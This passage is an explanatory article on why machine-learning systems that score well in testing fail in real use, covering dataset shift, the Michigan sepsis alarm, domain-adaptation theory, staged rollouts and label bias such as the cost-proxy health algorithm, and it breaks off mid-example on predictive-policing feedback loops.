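# Why AI systems that pass laboratory tests misbehave in real use, and how pilots and staged rollouts find the failures

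## What changes when a trained system leaves the laboratory

Machine-learning systems are programs that learn a task from recorded examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and they can do much worse in use than in their makers' tests. The University of Michigan Hospital used a program from Epic Systems to warn staff when a patient seemed to be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first Covid-19 patient, nurses complained of too many alarms and the hospital switched the program off.

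In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the trouble to a change in the patients during the pandemic, which altered the link between fever and bacterial sepsis that the program relied on. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the program's alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Between the third week before the first Covid-19 case and the third week after it, daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain why a larger share of them set off alerts. Wong and colleagues did not check whether the alerts were right, so nobody can tell from these counts how many of the extra ones were false.

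### How a system earns its test score

The makers of such a program start with past cases. Each case has an input (a patient's readings, say) and a right answer (sepsis or no sepsis), which practitioners call the label. Training adjusts the program until its guesses come as close to the labels as possible, on average. A score on those same cases would mean little, because a flexible program can in effect memorise its examples and then fail on new cases. So the makers split the cases at random, train the program on one part and count its errors on the other, the test set. They often repeat this with several different splits.

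Testing a system on held-back cases can reveal that it has memorised its training data, but not that the dataset differs from the cases the system will meet in use. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, point out that two random parts of one dataset come from the same population. The test score is a fair estimate for future patients only if they come from that population too.

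Dockès and colleagues give the example of a 2017 contest, with a million-dollar prize, to predict from chest scans who would be diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. The people in the dataset were smokers, and none had recently had pneumonia. A winning program could do very well on held-out scans from that dataset and still mistake another lung disease for cancer in an ordinary hospital. More scans from the same source would not help. Dockès and colleagues also trained programs to predict who smoked, using data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. When tested on older participants, programs trained on younger participants did worse than programs trained on older ones.

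### Three ways the data can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a system and the data it receives in use. Medical papers mostly call it dataset shift. Researchers sort it into three forms according to what changes and what stays the same.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the right answer for each input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a camera program trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. The night pictures are darker and have less contrast, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

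Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs, while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. For example, flu causes the same cough and fever in summer and winter, but far more people have it in winter, so a cough is stronger evidence of flu then. A program trained on summer patients would diagnose flu in too few winter patients.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and right answers. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that it can happen wherever a category depends on a frame of reference. For a program that sorts flats into cheap and expensive, a rent that was expensive twenty years ago may be a bargain now. When psychiatrists redrew the category of autism in their diagnostic manual, the correct diagnosis changed for some patients, so programs trained on the older diagnoses got them wrong.

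In real use, several kinds of change usually happen together. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, a design proposal with no measured results on this point, gives the hypothetical example of moving a heart-monitoring model from a general hospital in Boston to a specialist heart centre. The centre's patients may have higher blood readings because of who gets referred there (covariate shift). The proportion of patients who deteriorate may also differ (label shift). If the centre treats patients earlier, fewer of those with a given set of readings will go on to deteriorate (concept shift).

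*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* uses "covariate shift" for any change in the inputs, whether or not the right answer for a given input also changes. The narrower sense, in which those answers do not change, is more useful here because both the remedy for a shift and the guarantees theorists can prove about it depend on what has stayed the same.

### Counting the mistakes

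A program that answers yes or no can flag somebody it should have left alone (a false positive) or miss somebody it should have flagged (a false negative). The table below shows 100 intensive care patients, 11 of whom have sepsis. That proportion comes from *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, but the alarms are invented for illustration.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
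|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 79 | 81 |
| Total | 11 | 89 | 100 |

The program is right about 88 patients in 100, but a program that never raised an alarm would be right about 89. When the condition is rare, overall accuracy doesn't show how well a program detects it.

Three measures divide the same ten wrongly flagged people by different totals. The study behind the 11-to-89 split tested a model trained on admissions from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. On the later patients, the model produced seven more false alarms per 100 admissions and missed one more case of sepsis. The last column adds those changes to the table's invented figures.

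| Measure | The wrongly flagged, as a fraction of | Earlier patients | Later patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive share | everyone in the group | 10 of 100 (10%) | 17 of 100 (17%) |
| False positive rate | those in the group who should not be flagged | 10 of 89 (11%) | 17 of 89 (19%) |
| False discovery rate | everyone flagged in the group | 10 of 19 (53%) | 17 of 25 (68%) |

To compare men with women, or one ethnic group with another, one draws up a separate table for each.

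The false positive rate and the false discovery rate can be very different. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the program wrongly flagged about 12% of the hospital stays without sepsis, a false positive rate that looks tolerable. But sepsis occurred in only 3.3% of stays, so false alarms outnumbered true ones six to one, a false discovery rate of about 85%. A vendor could accurately quote the 12% figure to a nurse who finds that most of the alarms are false.

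Newer programs have the same problem. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2026, calculated that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would substantially reduce the number of alerts, but the share of correct ones would stay low. It also compared patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that performance depended mostly on how common sepsis was in each group. So a difference between two groups' figures is not by itself evidence of prejudice, because it may arise from sepsis being rarer in one of them.

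### Prejudice and the statistician's bias

In ordinary speech "bias" means prejudice, but in statistics it means systematic error, which leans the same way every time and so never averages out. A bathroom scale that adds two kilograms to everybody is biased in the statistical sense. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards institute NIST, stresses that such error can arise without any prejudice or intent to discriminate.

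A system's errors are harder to spot when the test answers contain the same errors. Suppose an employer's old appraisals rated women's work lower than it deserved. A program that reproduces those appraisals exactly will get a perfect score on the held-out test, because the same people wrote the training answers and the test answers.

The appraisers may not have meant any harm. Implicit bias is a tendency to judge groups of people differently without intending to or saying so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) gives the example of Frank, an imaginary man who sincerely believes that women and men are equally suited to careers but distrusts feedback from female colleagues and hires men over equally qualified women.

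Psychologists try to measure the tendency with timed sorting tasks, the best known of which is the Implicit Association Test. Subjects sort words or faces into paired categories as fast as possible, and researchers compare their speed on pairings that fit a stereotype with their speed on pairings that contradict it. In one review with more than 700,000 subjects, over 70% of white participants more easily paired black faces with negative words.

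Psychologists still argue about what the test measures, how well it predicts behaviour, and whether people are aware of their implicit biases. The philosopher Jennifer Saul defines these biases as unconscious, but recent findings challenge the view that people cannot report them. *The Heterogeneity of Implicit Bias* warns that broad definitions have led to misleading generalisations. The definition above leaves open whether people are aware of their biases.

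Suppose a firm buys a program that ranks job applicants, and one of its managers is prejudiced against women. His prejudice can affect hiring in three ways. His old appraisals may be among the records used to train the program. He may be the person who reads the rankings, and may accept them when a man comes first but second-guess them when a woman does. Or he may write the interview notes that the program takes as input. A laboratory test is a poor guide to all three. It treats the old records as the truth, nobody acts on the program's output, and the input comes from old notes that other people may have written.

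Having a person make the final decision does not fully solve the problem either. Schwartz and colleagues caution that being aware of a bias does not give people control over it.

### Two meanings of "unpredictable"

When people call a failure in real use unpredictable, they may mean that nobody could have forecast it or that nobody tested for it, and they may not notice the difference.

Finlayson and colleagues drew up a checklist of changes that disrupt medical AI systems. Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated the spread of flu from web searches, failed to capture the swine flu epidemic, which the checklist classes as a "black swan" event. Most of the listed changes are more ordinary. A hospital buys a different scanner, changes its diagnostic codes, or takes over rural practices whose patients differ from its own. A routine software update changes the meaning of a field in the patient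 record. Someone at the hospital knows the date of most of these changes in advance.

Other failures can be found without forecasting, by scoring existing data in a different way. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an opinion article by Mirugwe (2026), describes a later evaluation of Epic's sepsis model. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. For the same patients, the figure fell to 63% when the evaluators used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Mirugwe interprets the drop as evidence that the model had learned the doctors' suspicion rather than the patient's physiology.

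The Michigan case falls somewhere between the two. Hospital staff could not have predicted when a new virus would arrive, but in 2019 they could have asked what the alarm would do if the wards filled with patients who had a different feverish illness, and who had the authority to turn it off.

Some shifts stay hidden because the incident-reporting system has no way to record them. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes a hypothetical glucose monitor trained on data from obese younger men and then used on older men who are not obese. Its accuracy could decline gradually, but the US database of medical-device incidents offers no way to report the cause, because a changed mix of patients does not count as an "adverse event".

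### The stages between laboratory and full use

After scoring a system on held-out data, testers can run four more stages of testing, each of which adds some part of real use that the previous stage left out.

The first check is external validation, which means testing the finished system on data from a place or time not used to build it. This can catch a program that relies on patterns specific to one hospital, but it is less reliable when the two datasets share a flaw. Dockès and colleagues observe that if patients with severe symptoms are hard to recruit, they will probably be missing from both datasets.

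The next step is a silent trial, or shadow mode, in which the system runs on live cases but its output is hidden from the people making decisions. Finlayson and colleagues recommend one whenever a hospital brings a model into a new clinical setting. A silent trial tests the system on the inputs of a normal working day, but it cannot show how people respond to the output. Their response can also cause harm. Their checklist includes a mammography aid that radiologists relied on so heavily that they became worse at detecting disease themselves.

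A pilot puts a system's output in front of the people who would use it. The use is real but limited in place, time or number of people, and it comes before a decision to expand. Amsterdam ran a pilot on welfare applications.

In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) took programs that screen for diabetic eye disease through several of these steps in northern India. They first ran three commercial programs on eye photographs from 250 people with diabetes. Human graders found disease in 27.5% of the eyes, but one program flagged 89.2%. The team chose a different program, which caught 68% of the diseased eyes and cleared 96% of the healthy ones. A two-week trial at two hospitals then revealed practical problems, such as weak internet connections and slow results.

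A single community health centre then used the program to screen 343 patients. By then the company had altered it to grade the stages of the disease and advise on referral, so it was not quite the program that the team had validated. The centre referred 64 people for further care. The team reached 28 of them by telephone and found that nine had followed the advice, five of whom had gone to facilities with no eye care. Eleven people said they had not gone because it was harvest season, an obstacle that accuracy figures would not have revealed.

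The last stage is the staged rollout, in which the system is released to growing fractions of users, with a check before each increase. Its advantage over a pilot is mainly that it reaches more people. A fault that affects one user in ten thousand will almost certainly not appear among 343 patients, but it should appear about ten times among a hundred thousand users, where it can be found if someone is looking for it.

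## What theory can promise when the data change

*Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) points out that most guarantees about learning systems assume an environment that never changes. Without that assumption, a guarantee needs some other link between the old data and the new. Theorists have worked out which links are strong enough to support one, and their results depend on stating exactly what changes and what stays the same.

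### The three shifts in symbols

X stands for a case's input and Y for its right answer. P(X) describes how often each input occurs, and P(Y) how often each answer does. P(Y|X), read as "the probability of Y given X", describes how often each answer is right among cases with a particular input. For a sepsis alarm, it is the proportion of patients with a given set of readings who have sepsis. P(X|Y) describes how often each set of readings occurs among patients who have sepsis, and among those who don't.

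In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, and the other distributions may change too.

These definitions overlap, because label shift also changes P(Y|X). For example, a cough is stronger evidence of flu in winter, when flu is more common. Anyone who knows how common flu has become can calculate the new P(Y|X) from the old one. Other kinds of concept shift have no such formula, and only newly labelled examples show what has changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the most common mistake as naming a shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable is stable.

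### Two worked examples

Suppose a camera system that looks for pedestrians errs on 2% of day images and 20% of night images. If 10% of its test images were taken at night, its error rate in the test is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. A delivery firm then installs it in vans that drive mostly after dark, so 60% of the images are taken at night. The same system's error rate is now 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.8%. This kind of change, in which the mix of images shifts but the right answer for each image stays the same, is called covariate shift.

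The error rate rose by 9 percentage points, which is the change in the share of night images (0.5) times the difference between the day and night error rates (18 points). If either number were zero, the error rate would not have risen. The delivery firm can't calculate this if the maker publishes only the 3.8%. With separate error rates for day and night, the firm could have calculated the 12.8% before buying.

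A medical test can illustrate label shift. Suppose the test detects 90% of the people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). The table shows the test's results per 1,000 people as the disease becomes rarer.

| | Half have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 450 | 45 |
| False alarms | 50 | 95 |
| Alarms that are right | 90% | 32% |
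| People the test judges correctly | 90% | 90% |

The test's overall accuracy is 90% and its false positive rate is 10% in both columns, but the false discovery rate rises from 10% to 68%. A developer who builds a test on a balanced dataset, with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, should expect a similar rise in an ordinary clinic.

The clinic can correct for the change if it knows how common the disease is there. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by nine, because sick people test positive nine times as often as healthy ones. Odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1, but odds of 1 to 19 become only 9 to 19, a 32% chance of disease. If the test produces a graded score, the clinic can require a higher score before raising an alarm, but it will then miss more sick people.

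Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, measured a similar loss. They studied programs that sort users' requests by what the user wants and decline to answer when their confidence is too low. The target was for at least 90% of answers to be right. When 30% of the requests fitted none of the categories, only 75.3% of the answers were right. Correcting for the exact new frequencies raised that to 93.5%, but the programs then answered only 45.5% of requests. Nobody knows the exact frequencies in real use, and with estimates the programs answered 68.7% of requests and got 86.7% of those right, short of the target.

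### Reweighting the old data

The standard remedy for covariate shift is importance weighting, which makes old cases count for more if they resemble the new ones. For the camera system it works like this:

1. The delivery firm collects images from its vans. Nobody needs to label them.
2. For each kind of image, the firm divides its share of the new images by its share of the old. Night images get a weight of 60/10 = 6, and day images a weight of 40/90, or about 0.44.
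3. The firm multiplies each error on the old, labelled images by the weight of the image.
4. It adds up the weighted errors to estimate the error rate in use, or retrains the system to make that total as small as possible.

Suppose the system made 18 errors on the 900 day images in the old test set and 20 on the 100 night images. After weighting, the day errors count as 8 and the night errors as 120, for a total of 128 per 1,000 images, or 12.8% as before. Real inputs rarely fall into two distinct groups, so practitioners often train a second program to tell old inputs from new ones, then compute the weights from its estimates.

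The method works only if P(Y|X) has stayed the same, because it uses old labels in place of new ones. It also needs enough old examples of whatever has become common. If the test set had contained only one night image, that image would have had a weight of 600. The estimated error rate would have been about 0.8% if the system got it right and about 61% if it got it wrong. With no night images, step 2 would have divided by zero.

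No method can fill that gap from the data alone. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible worlds, which for the camera system could be two cities. The cities have the same images, and the right answers are the same by day but opposite at night. A system trained on labelled day images will be the same in both cities. Its answer for any night image is right in one city and wrong in the other, so it must get at least half the night images wrong in at least one city.

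Nothing in the training images excludes a city where pedestrians stop counting as pedestrians after dark, so engineers have to rule it out from their knowledge of the world. In less extreme cases, many models fit the training data equally well but behave differently in use, a problem researchers call underspecification.

### A ceiling on the error in use

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a ceiling on how badly a system can do in a new setting. They call a setting a "domain", and their result covers tasks with two possible answers. For any model in the family under consideration:

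error in use ≤ error in the training domain + ½d + λ

The first term is the ordinary error rate, which a test on held-back cases estimates.

The second term contains d, a distance between the old inputs and the new. Any two models from the family disagree on some fraction of the old inputs and some fraction of the new ones. The largest difference between those two fractions, over all pairs of models, is ½d. A change in the inputs therefore adds nothing to d if it doesn't affect how often any two models in the family disagree.

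The third term, λ (the Greek letter lambda), is the sum of the error rates in the two domains for the single model that does best across both. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that a company trains on one group's email and then gives to a new user. If everyone agrees about what spam is, one filter could work for all of them, and λ is small. If the new user wants the shop newsletters that the others throw away, no single filter suits everyone, and λ is large.

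The proof takes three steps. Call the trained model h and the best joint model h*.

1. On the new data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. So its error in use is at most the error of h* there plus their rate of disagreement there.
2. By the definition of d, their rate of disagreement on the new data exceeds their rate on the old data by at most ½d.
3. On the old data, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their two error rates.

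Adding these up gives the training-domain error of h, plus ½d, plus the two error rates of h*, which together make λ.

A tester can estimate the distance without labels by mixing old and new inputs and training a second program to tell them apart. If the program does no better than guessing, the estimated distance is zero. If it is right 60% of the time, ½d is about 0.2. With a training-domain error of 4% and a λ of 3%, the ceiling on the error in use would then be about 4% + 20% + 3% = 27%.

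That calculation leaves out an allowance for having only a sample of inputs, and this allowance can be large. For example, each model in a family might classify an input by comparing a weighted sum of nine measurements with a cutoff. With 100,000 unlabelled inputs from each domain and 95% confidence, the theorem's formula then adds an allowance of about 20 percentage points.

The ceiling can also be far above the true error. For the delivery vans, the share of night images rose from 10% to 60%. If the family contains two models that agree on every day image and disagree on every night image, ½d is 0.5. The ceiling is then at least 3.8% + 50% = 53.8%, although the vans' real error rate is 12.8%. A ceiling that high is useless as a forecast, and the formula is more helpful as a list of the ways a system can fail in a new place, because a low test error rules out only the first.

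Nobody can measure λ without correct answers from the new domain, so Ben-David and colleagues treat adaptation as possible only when λ is small.

Many engineers have tried to lower the ceiling by transforming the inputs until old and new look alike. Wu, Winston and colleagues warn in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* that reducing the first two terms this way can increase the third by any amount. In the medical test, suppose half the old patients have the disease and 5% of the new ones do, and an engineer makes the two sets of transformed readings match exactly. A program that is perfect on the old patients calls half of them sick, so it must call half of the new patients sick too. At least 45% of the new patients get a wrong answer, even though the training error and the distance are both zero. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*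 (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) also gives a counterexample in which low training error and matching features do not lead to success in the new domain.

### When no method can succeed

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) showed that a better proof cannot always lower the ceiling on error. The paper examined three assumptions: that the old and new inputs are similar, that some model in the family does well on both domains, and that the shift is a covariate shift, meaning P(Y|X) is the same in both. If either of the first two fails, the remaining assumptions cannot guarantee success for any learning method that gets no labels from the new domain.

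The two cities show what happens when the inputs are not similar. In each city, a single rule could be right both by day and by night, and each image has one fixed answer. But the night images look nothing like the day images, so the training data don't indicate which city the system is in.

Similar inputs are not enough either. Suppose the input is a whole number from 1 to 100, all the old inputs are odd and all the new ones are even. Each model in the family can only set a cut-off and answer "yes" on one side of it. Odd and even numbers are spread evenly over the same range, so for these models the distance between the domains is almost zero. Suppose also that the right answer is "yes" only for odd numbers above 50 and even numbers up to 50. A model that learns "yes above 50" makes no errors on the old data and gets every new case wrong.

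The shift in this example counts as a covariate shift because no number appears in both datasets, so no number can have a different answer in each. Ben David, Lu and colleagues call the covariate-shift assumption "rather weak". It restricts the new answers only for inputs that also appear in the old data, and detailed inputs such as photographs or patient records almost never repeat exactly.

They also proved that reweighting cannot be trusted in general. Some pairs of tasks look identical in all the data available to the learner, yet reweighting greatly improves the result in one and badly damages it in the other. An engineer cannot tell from the data which of the two tasks they have.

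Stronger assumptions make guarantees possible, but the learner sometimes needs a great deal of data. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions about how the domains are related, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of those examples can be unlabelled inputs from the new domain, which are often much cheaper than labelled ones. Zhao describes another recent approach, testable learning with distribution shift, in which the learner receives labelled old data and unlabelled new data and must either produce a model with low error or reject the new data as too different.

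### Why watching the inputs is not enough

Many organisations watch for trouble by comparing the inputs a system receives this month with those it received in testing. Suppose a hospital adopts a stricter definition of sepsis on 1 January. The same kinds of patients arrive with the same readings, so P(X) has not changed. The program flags the same share of patients as before, because its output depends only on the readings. But some alarms that would have been right in December are now wrong, and no amount of input data can reveal this.

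An input monitor can also raise an alarm when a change in the inputs is harmless. For example, a new camera may make every image slightly brighter without causing more errors. So an alarm is a reason to check some of the system's answers, and the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the system is working well.

Checking a few answers may not reveal the change quickly either. Priye and colleagues simulated concept shift by changing a fraction of their programs' confident correct answers into errors without changing the inputs. Their monitor watched the inputs and also obtained the right answer for 5% of requests. But when the shift affected 2.5% of the confident correct answers, the monitor detected it within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. A shift that small is hard to detect because it adds only two or three errors per 100 checked answers, which could easily be chance. A monitor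 that reacts to so few extra errors will raise many false alarms.

Reweighting cannot repair this kind of shift because each input is as common as it was before, so every weight equals one. Priye and colleagues instead gave the programs fresh labels. At a shift of 5%, this raised the share of right answers back to 91.3%, but the programs answered only about half of the requests. At 10%, no run could meet the required standard, and the programs stopped answering.

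### Shifts that nobody can date

Some changes are easy to recognise when they happen but hard to predict. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, a preprint by an independent researcher, studies a world that is either calm or in crisis, with a fixed chance at each step of moving from one to the other. As in the delivery van example, with crisis in place of night, the expected change in a model's error equals the difference between the future and past shares of time spent in crisis, times the difference between the model's error rates in crisis and in calm.

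Poudel proves that some loss is unavoidable if the training data contain only calm periods. Two worlds can have identical calm periods but different crises, and every learning method falls short of the best possible model in at least one of them. The shortfall is at least ½d times the chance of a crisis, where d is now the distance between calm and crisis. More calm data do not reduce this loss. Once the training data include some crises, the loss shrinks slowly as data accumulate, because neighbouring days resemble each other. Suppose the chance of entering a crisis is 1% a day and the chance of leaving one is 4%. Under Poudel's formula, 2,000 days of data, about eight years of stock trading, are then equivalent to only ten independent observations.

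Poudel tested the theory on daily prices of ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025. He or she trained five kinds of model on eight years of data to predict whether an index would rise or fall the next day, then scored them on the following two years. A penalty calculated from the share of crisis days that actually occurred tracked the change in error well, with a rank correlation of 0.729 (1 would be a perfect match). When Poudel estimated the chance of a crisis from the training years alone, the correlation was 0.084, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

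The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Poudel's penalty and the measured change in error both contain the difference between the past and future shares of crisis days, so they were bound to move together to some extent. The second figure is more informative. A program could separate calm days from crisis days almost perfectly, yet the training data did not help estimate how many crisis days lay ahead. The users of the Michigan sepsis alarm faced a similar problem in 2020, although a hospital is very different from a two-state model of stock prices.

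If a system errs on at most 20% of images in every known condition, it errs on at most 20% of any mixture of those conditions, however the mixture changes over time. Zhao describes a training method based on this idea, called group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the error in the worst group instead of the average error. For the camera system, it would concentrate on the night images, which ordinary training can neglect because they are only a tenth of the data. But the method requires a group label for each training case, and it offers no protection for a group that is missing from the data.

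### Checking the assumptions at a new site

Theory can establish which assumptions a guarantee needs, but not whether they hold at a particular hospital. Unlabelled records are enough to compare the hospital's patients with those in the original data. Checking whether the same readings still indicate the same illness also requires someone to determine the correct diagnoses for some of the hospital's own patients. If those diagnoses are biased, the results of the check will be biased too.

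Even a few local cases with known answers can help in training. Ben-David and colleagues analysed a method that weights local errors by α and old errors by 1 − α. The weighted error then differs from the true error in use by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). With ½d at 0.2 and λ at 0.03, this limit is 23 percentage points when the method uses only old data and 11.5 when α is one half. Putting all the weight on the local cases removes this gap, but a model trained on a handful of patients will be unreliable because the sample is small. In an experiment on classifying the sentiment of texts, Ben-David and colleagues found that an intermediate weight could do better than using either dataset alone or counting every case equally.

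Proving that a system is good enough takes more labels than improving it. Priye and colleagues calculated how many labelled cases a tester needs to certify, with 95% confidence, that a system's error rate is at most 10%. If the true rate is 5%, 179 cases give an 80% chance of certification. Certifying fifty groups of people separately takes 450 cases from each. If the true rate is 9%, that number rises to 13,407 per group, or about 670,000 in all. The certificate applies only to the conditions in which the tester collected the cases, so if conditions change again, the tester needs new ones.

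## How human prejudice enters the data and returns through decisions

Labels from a new site can correct a system only if they are right. Most labels come from people who either judged a case or decided which cases to look into, and the program learns any prejudice in those decisions.

### When the label is somebody's opinion

Suppose a firm has 100 male and 100 female employees, and 60 people in each group deserve a good appraisal. The appraisers give good appraisals to 60 men but only 40 women. If these appraisals were held back from training and used to test programs, a program that judged everybody correctly would disagree with the appraisers about at least 20 women, so it would score at most 90%. A program that copied the appraisers would score 100%, so an engineer who picked the program with the better score would pick the prejudiced one.

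Deleting the employees' sex from the data does not solve this, because other facts can stand in for it. Suppose 80 of the women work part-time and only 20 of the men do, and the appraisers don't care about working hours. Then 44% of part-timers have a good appraisal, against 56% of full-timers, and the program learns to mark down part-timers, including the men. On average it gives women a 46% chance of a good appraisal and men a 54% chance, a gap more than a third the size of the appraisers' 20-point gap.

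If the appraisals had been fair, part-timers and full-timers would have received equally good ratings, and the program would have ignored working hours. Including working hours does harm here only because the appraisals used as labels are biased.

Data often contains stand-ins for traits such as race and gender. Loftus, Russell and colleagues point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) that an address often predicts race fairly accurately, and that a person's vocabulary can reveal their gender or upbringing. In *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020), Kusner and Loftus give the example of a defendant's number of previous offences, which can reflect racial bias in earlier policing. Removing every feature tainted in these ways may leave researchers with no data.

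With the biased appraisals, extra data would make the program's predictions more biased. Each new clue to an employee's sex would bring the program closer to the full 20-point gap, and its test score would go up. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widespread belief to the contrary, that extra data can only help a prediction because training will discard whatever is uninformative.

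### Cost in place of illness

A proxy label is a recorded quantity that a model is trained to predict in place of the intended one. The best-documented case involves a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the program predicted the cost of patients' care instead of how ill they were, and so underestimated the needs of black patients.

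Obermeyer and colleagues had unusual access to a commercial program's inputs, scores and training target, covering 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The program used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict the cost of their care in the next. It did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score for the extra help, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

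The researchers then compared black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with equal scores.

The program predicted cost about equally well for both groups, though. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The gap in health arose because about $1,800 a year less was spent on black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including transport, work and child care, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors, and an accurate forecast of cost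 reproduces the effects of them all.

To test whether the label was the cause, the team trained three new programs in the same way on the same patients, changing only the label each program learned to predict. The table describes the patients each program placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Training target | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
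|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each program predicted all three quantities reasonably well, so any of them could have passed an accuracy test. But the choice of target almost doubled the share of black patients.

The paper's most quoted figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation measures need by the number of chronic conditions, which is reasonable but is also a choice of label. If black patients see doctors less often, some of their conditions may have gone undiagnosed, and the true gap would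 be larger.

Doctors had the final say on enrolment, and they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking patients at random within each score band would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed it. At equal scores, black patients had a combined 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed only the program's target, to a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. That result measures who would get a high score, and nobody had yet shown that patients became healthier.

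### Files that nobody opened

Sometimes the recorded answers are correct but exist only for people whom somebody chose to examine, release, hire or lend to. Researchers call these selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a court can find out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the defendant is free until then. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other cases in medical testing, child welfare, financial auditing and consumer credit. Amsterdam had to ask whether the records behind its welfare program had the same problem.

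Suppose a benefits office holds files on 1,000 immigrants and 1,000 people born in the country. In both groups, one file in ten contains an error. The inspectors distrust immigrants and examine four times as many of their files.

| | Immigrants | Native-born |
|---|---|---|
| Files with an error | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| Files examined | 400 (40%) | 100 (10%) |
| Errors found | 40 | 10 |
| Error rate in the records | 4% | 1% |

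The recorded rates differ because the office counts every unopened file as correct. Dividing the errors found by the number of files examined gives 10% for both groups, which is right if the inspectors picked files at random. But if they opened a native-born person's file only when something looked odd, they might find errors in 30 of the 100. The rate per examined file would then be 30% for the native-born and 10% for immigrants, although the true rates are still equal.

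*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) states this problem formally. The office wants to know P(Y=1|X), the probability of an error given what is in the file, but training on examined files estimates P(Y=1|X, D=1), where D=1 means that a human decided to examine the file. The two are equal only if the inspectors' choices depended on nothing relevant beyond X, and an inspector's hunch usually draws on information that isn't recorded in the database.

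### How decisions make the next year's data

Now the office lets a program divide its 500 inspections in proportion to the recorded error rates, 4 to 1, so immigrants get 400 inspections and native-born people get 100. The inspectors again find 40 errors among immigrants and 10 among native-born people. Retraining the program on the new records therefore changes nothing, even if every inspector who distrusted immigrants has since retired.

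If the office instead uses all 500 inspections on immigrants, the group with the higher recorded error rate, inspectors will find 50 errors among them and none among native-born people. From then on, the records will contain no evidence that native-born people make errors.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled this process in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* with one police officer and two districts. An urn holds red and black balls, one colour for each district. Every day the police draw a ball, send the officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of that colour.

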